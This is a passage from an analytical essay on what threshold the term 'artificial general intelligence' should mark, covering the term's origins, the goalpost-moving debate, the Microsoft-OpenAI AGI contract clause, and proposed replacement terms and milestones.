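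The comparison may understate the size of the unclear region. A driver crosses all the possible borders of the Bay Area within a few hours, while AI could pass some thresholds for AGI years before others. The order in which AI passes them is also less predictable than the order of towns along a road, because it depends on which abilities developers improve first.

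## Which threshold has the best claim to the word

Anyone who prefers one threshold for AGI needs a reason that doesn't depend on the answer they want. They can appeal to what the term originally meant, to what people mean by it now, or to what makes a definition useful.

### How the term began

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud. It warns that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They also had to be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, flying a plane or planning a battle. He did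 not require them to be conscious or to work like a brain.

Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, and another group came up with it independently around 2002. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel liked its echo of the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He preferred it to "strong AI" because calling programs as good as Deep Blue "weak AI" seemed insulting. But he also admitted that "general" was problematic, since no real intelligence is totally general. According to Huxiu, Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion in about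 2005 that he had used the term first.

The new name was partly a complaint about the rest of the field. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that some researchers thought their colleagues had become too focused on single tasks such as chess, and wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls the term "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone else's work was less meaningful.

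Early definitions were loose. In their 2007 book, Goertzel and Pennachin said that general intelligence was not a fully well-defined term. They described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve complex problems in a variety of contexts, and could learn to solve problems they had not known about when they were created. Legg and Hutter published their formula the same year. In a 2014 review of the field, Goertzel fell back on Nilsson's goal of a system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

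These definitions emphasise learning new things and doing people's work rather than the number of tasks at which a system beats most people, so they fit the learning and work views of the threshold better than the majority argument. However, the people who popularised the term wanted above all to distinguish general systems from narrow ones like Deep Blue, and today's language models are clearly general by that contrast alone.

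### The charge of moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of raising the standard whenever AI meets it. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard reports a friend's argument that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. Béchard also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that whenever machines acquire an ability that seemed uniquely human, people dismiss it as merely mechanical. Chess mattered less to discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue won, and GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news.

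A more radical version of the charge is that AGI, as people understood it in 2010, arrived around 2021. On this account, a system only had to do something like play chess, talk about the game and then discuss philosophy. People who now say AGI has not arrived are often waiting for AI that can take over AI research, which earlier writers called "seed AI".

This is partly true, because many people now associate AGI with AI that improves itself. But the early sources do not support the claim that researchers in 2010 had an agreed definition that language models later met. The clearest definition at the time was the ability to learn any job a person can do. The models of 2021 were far from meeting it, and it is doubtful that even the models of late 2026 can learn an ordinary job and remember it a year later.

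The friend's argument about 1995 is also weaker than it sounds, because people's judgment would have depended on how long they had used the system. Most would probably have been amazed after an hour of conversation, but they might have changed their minds after employing it for three months. Nobody in 1995 had encountered a system that could discuss law and physics fluently but could not remember last week, so they had no reason to decide whether one would count.

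This is why changing a test can be reasonable. Deep Blue could play chess without the other abilities that good human players have, which showed researchers that chess was a poor guide to those abilities. Similarly, doctors would stop relying on a blood test if they found it often came back positive in healthy people.

It is less reasonable to respond to each success by asking for something most people could never do. Béchard's examples include solving PhD-level mathematics, writing prizewinning fiction and making a fortune on the stock market. This criticism is fair against sceptics who make such demands, but not against those who ask for lasting memory or the ability to learn a job. In 2005, Nilsson was already asking for systems that could learn jobs.

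Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the opposite charge. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for years. In their view, people who say AGI has arrived have weakened the term by equating it with good results on benchmarks, often when they or their companies stood to gain. They also see definitions based on economically useful work as a recent attempt to redefine the term.

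Learning and adaptability were central to the idea of AGI from early on, and a high benchmark score would not have been enough. But the economic definition is not new either. Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing people in industrial and military work, and Nilsson wanted machines to do paid jobs. There was also no precise original standard to weaken. Legg and Hutter's formula has no pass mark, so it can't be used to show that current systems fall short of AGI.

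Both sides therefore overstate how settled the term once was. Even a clear original definition would not determine what the term means now, because the meanings of words change. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living, and it is now the accepted word for a machine.

### What people mean by it now

Dictionaries leave this question open. Wiktionary defines artificial general intelligence as AI that "matches or exceeds the intelligence and capabilities of human beings", without specifying which human beings or which capabilities. Other common definitions require human-level ability at "most or all" cognitive tasks. Much of the dispute is over whether to require most or all, since a system with uneven abilities can meet the first standard but not the second.

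Public opinion doesn't help much either. According to Todd, only about 10% of the public know what AGI stands for, and only about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference seemed to know. Even fewer of the public probably have a considered opinion about the threshold, since someone can know what the letters stand for without having one.

In a survey cited in early 2025, about three quarters of AI experts doubted that scaling up language models would lead to AGI. Presumably, most of them did not think the models of the time had already reached it. But the survey is too old to show what researchers think of GPT-6 Astra, and their forecasts don't show which threshold each of them had in mind.

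These figures weaken the claim that the majority threshold is the common-sense one. If nine in ten people do not know what AGI stands for, there is no common public use of the term. Calling the threshold "common-sense" can only mean that many people would draw the line there if someone explained the question to them, and that is a guess. Greg Brockman made a similar guess when he predicted that a model around Astra's generation would cross most people's AGI threshold.

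A survey could test both guesses, but the results would depend heavily on the wording. Someone might say yes when asked whether AI is smarter than most people, thinking of its mathematics, but no when asked whether it could take over their job next week and still be doing it well months later. The survey would have to describe a system's strengths and weaknesses, then ask whether it had reached the human level overall. It would also have to present the strengths first to some people and the weaknesses first to others, in case the order affected their answers.

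Films may have given people a higher standard than the majority count. The philosopher P. D. Magnus writes in *Turing cycles* that talk of AGI brings to mind characters such as C-3PO from *Star Wars* and Commander Data from *Star Trek*. Both can hold a conversation, but they also remember their friends and keep a job. If most people have machines like these in mind, the common-sense threshold would require much more than written answers.

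### What the label is for

A definition can also be better or worse for a purpose. Todd argues that calling today's systems AGI is "rhetorically deflationary". He thinks AI that can do almost everything people can do might cause explosive economic growth, bring a century of scientific progress in a decade, or take power away from humans. If people hear that AGI is already here and see that life is much the same, they may conclude that these warnings were exaggerated.

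The opposite worry is that withholding the label hides how far AI has come. If people keep saying "not yet" while AI overtakes them at one task after another, they may fail to prepare for changes already under way. Béchard warns that if the targets keep moving, the intelligence that arrives "may be one we hardly recognize".

Both effects are plausible, and they may occur in different audiences. An announcement that AGI has arrived could mislead someone who has read predictions that it will transform the economy, while a statement that it has not arrived could mislead someone who thinks chatbots only repeat what is on the internet. In either case, saying what the system can and cannot do would prevent the misunderstanding better than choosing a label. Choosing a definition for its effect on an audience is also risky, because companies can do the same to promote their products.

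Laws need a definition for a different reason, since they have to specify which systems they cover. Mitchell told Scientific American that different definitions of AGI could change how governments apply policies that use the term. The computer scientist Pei Wang thinks it would be impossible to write a regulation that fits every definition. A law can avoid the problem by naming specific dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, since a system can have these without being general.

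### When money depended on the definition

The most serious attempt to define AGI precisely was in a business contract. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Huxiu, the clause was meant to protect OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity, on the theory that AGI would be too important for one company to own.

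*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the move from the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which was too vague for a contract worth billions, to a financial test. Under a later agreement, which press reports made public in December 2024, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

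In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. On 27 April 2026 they replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence to its models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

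These changes made the agreement easier to apply but did little to define general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow system that was very good at choosing advertisements, while a fully general system would never qualify if its makers gave it away. The panel would make the decision, but the announcement described no test for it to use, and the dates require no judgement about AI.

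The end of the clause also affects how much weight to give OpenAI's later statements. While Microsoft's rights depended on AGI, a formal declaration would have had to withstand scrutiny from a partner with a lot to lose. By September 2026, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without affecting the contract. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it. Huxiu declines to infer a motive from the order of events, which seems fair, but OpenAI's claim is still weaker evidence than one made with money at risk.

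### The threshold with the strongest claim

No threshold is best on all these grounds, but some have a stronger claim than others. A profit target has little to do with intelligence. A standard that requires the best expert's ability at every task would exclude every human. One that requires only a wide range of abilities doesn't require human-level performance.

The strongest candidate is a modest version of the learning and job standards. A system would meet it if it could start an ordinary, unfamiliar job that can be done at a computer, learn it about as well as a typical new employee, and retain what it learned. This is close to what Nilsson and the early AGI researchers wanted. Nearly all adults could learn some such job with training, so most people could meet this standard. It also captures much of what Todd thinks is important about AGI, because a system that could learn one ordinary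 job after another would be more like a new worker than a tool.

This standard has weaknesses too. A person with severe amnesia might fail it and still have general intelligence, so failing it doesn't prove that a mind lacks general intelligence. Doing one job would not show generality, so people would have to agree on how many jobs to test and which ones. The standard also ignores the mental work that people do outside their jobs, such as raising children.

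The majority threshold has a weaker claim to the word "AGI", mainly because it leaves out learning. It is still a legitimate thing to measure, and someone who says "AI is AGI, by which I mean that it beats most people at most written tasks" has made a clear claim that may well be true. Without that explanation, the claim would mislead the many listeners who take "AGI" to mean a system that can also learn and remember.

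### Giving up the word

Fortune (2026) reports that some computer scientists avoid the term "artificial general intelligence" because they consider it impossible to define or measure, while others think companies like it because a vague goal makes it easy to claim progress.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, reject it because they think human intelligence is not general. They argue that people seem general only because we judge generality by what people can do. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

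That is true, but "general" rarely means "universal". A general practitioner does not perform brain surgery, and a general store does not sell everything. Goldfeder and colleagues expect to be accused of arguing about semantics, and reply that the name matters when it describes the goal of a whole field. They worry that this name encourages researchers to imitate people instead of building something better. That is a good reason to choose a different research goal, but it doesn't show that comparing AI with people is meaningless.

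They also argue that no system could be good at everything, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about have a lot in common, so one system can be good at a great many of them.

Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They do not define "useful", and say that the choice makes little difference to their argument. But it would make a big difference to any measurement, because a system might learn programming quickly and social skills slowly. Anyone measuring it would still have to choose which tasks to include and how to weight them.

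In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) make the political objection that definitions of AGI mostly suit the people trying to build it, and that the promise of AGI helps technology companies attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability. They link this promise to Stargate, a huge programme of data centre construction, and to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States. The psychologist Alison Gopnik similarly calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan" in Scientific American. She thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence, because different abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

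The warning about self-interest is sound but, as with Huang's declaration, a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as programs proficient at one thing, predicting words. That describes their initial training better than their current abilities, which include proving theorems and operating ordinary software. Even if everyone dropped the word, people would still have to decide how to respond to systems with these abilities.

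Magnus objects to treating "general intelligence" and "AGI" as interchangeable. He says people needed the second term only because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover all sorts of machine learning, and that "AGI" now suggests something close to superintelligence. His history is only partly right, since Goertzel's group chose the name years before the current boom, when they were unhappy with how narrow research had become. His main point does not depend on that history. He considers human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities, so he thinks AI has it in one sense but not in another. That answer is accurate, but it doesn't help someone who has to make a single decision, such as whether to put a system in charge of a project.

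Forecasters have tried to replace the word with a series of milestones. The group AI Futures lists an Automated Coder, which could replace an AI project's programming staff, followed by a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could fully automate AI research. Todd suggests testing for automated research by asking whether progress would slow down more if the project stopped using the AI than if it fired all its human researchers. That would be much easier to apply than a test of general intelligence, at least in principle.

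Some of the later milestones are less precise than they look. A Superintelligent AI Researcher must be ahead of the project's best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median researcher. Suppose the median researcher makes one discovery a year and the best makes three. If we measure the gap by subtraction, the best researcher is two discoveries ahead, so the AI must be four ahead of the best and make seven a year. If we measure it by ratio, the best researcher makes three times as many as the median, so the AI must make nine times as many as the best, or 27 a year.

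Todd also considers some broader replacements. "Transformative AI", from the writer Holden Karnofsky, means AI that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The policy researcher Helen Toner has suggested "human-level AI", a term whose vagueness is at least obvious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a "drop-in remote worker" that an employer could hire for almost any remote job.

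| Replacement | What it makes clearer | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | The importance of learning | The comparison with an ordinary person |
| A profile of separate abilities | Where AI is strong and weak | A single verdict |
| Automated Coder | One important effect on AI research | Breadth, since the system could be poor at everything else |
| Transformative AI | The scale of the consequences | A way to tell in advance which systems will qualify |
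| Human-level AI | That people are the standard | Systems that transform society without being much like people |
| Drop-in remote worker | Whether AI can do whole jobs | Mental abilities that people use outside work |

None of these has displaced the original. Todd notes that almost all search traffic is still for "AI" and "AGI".
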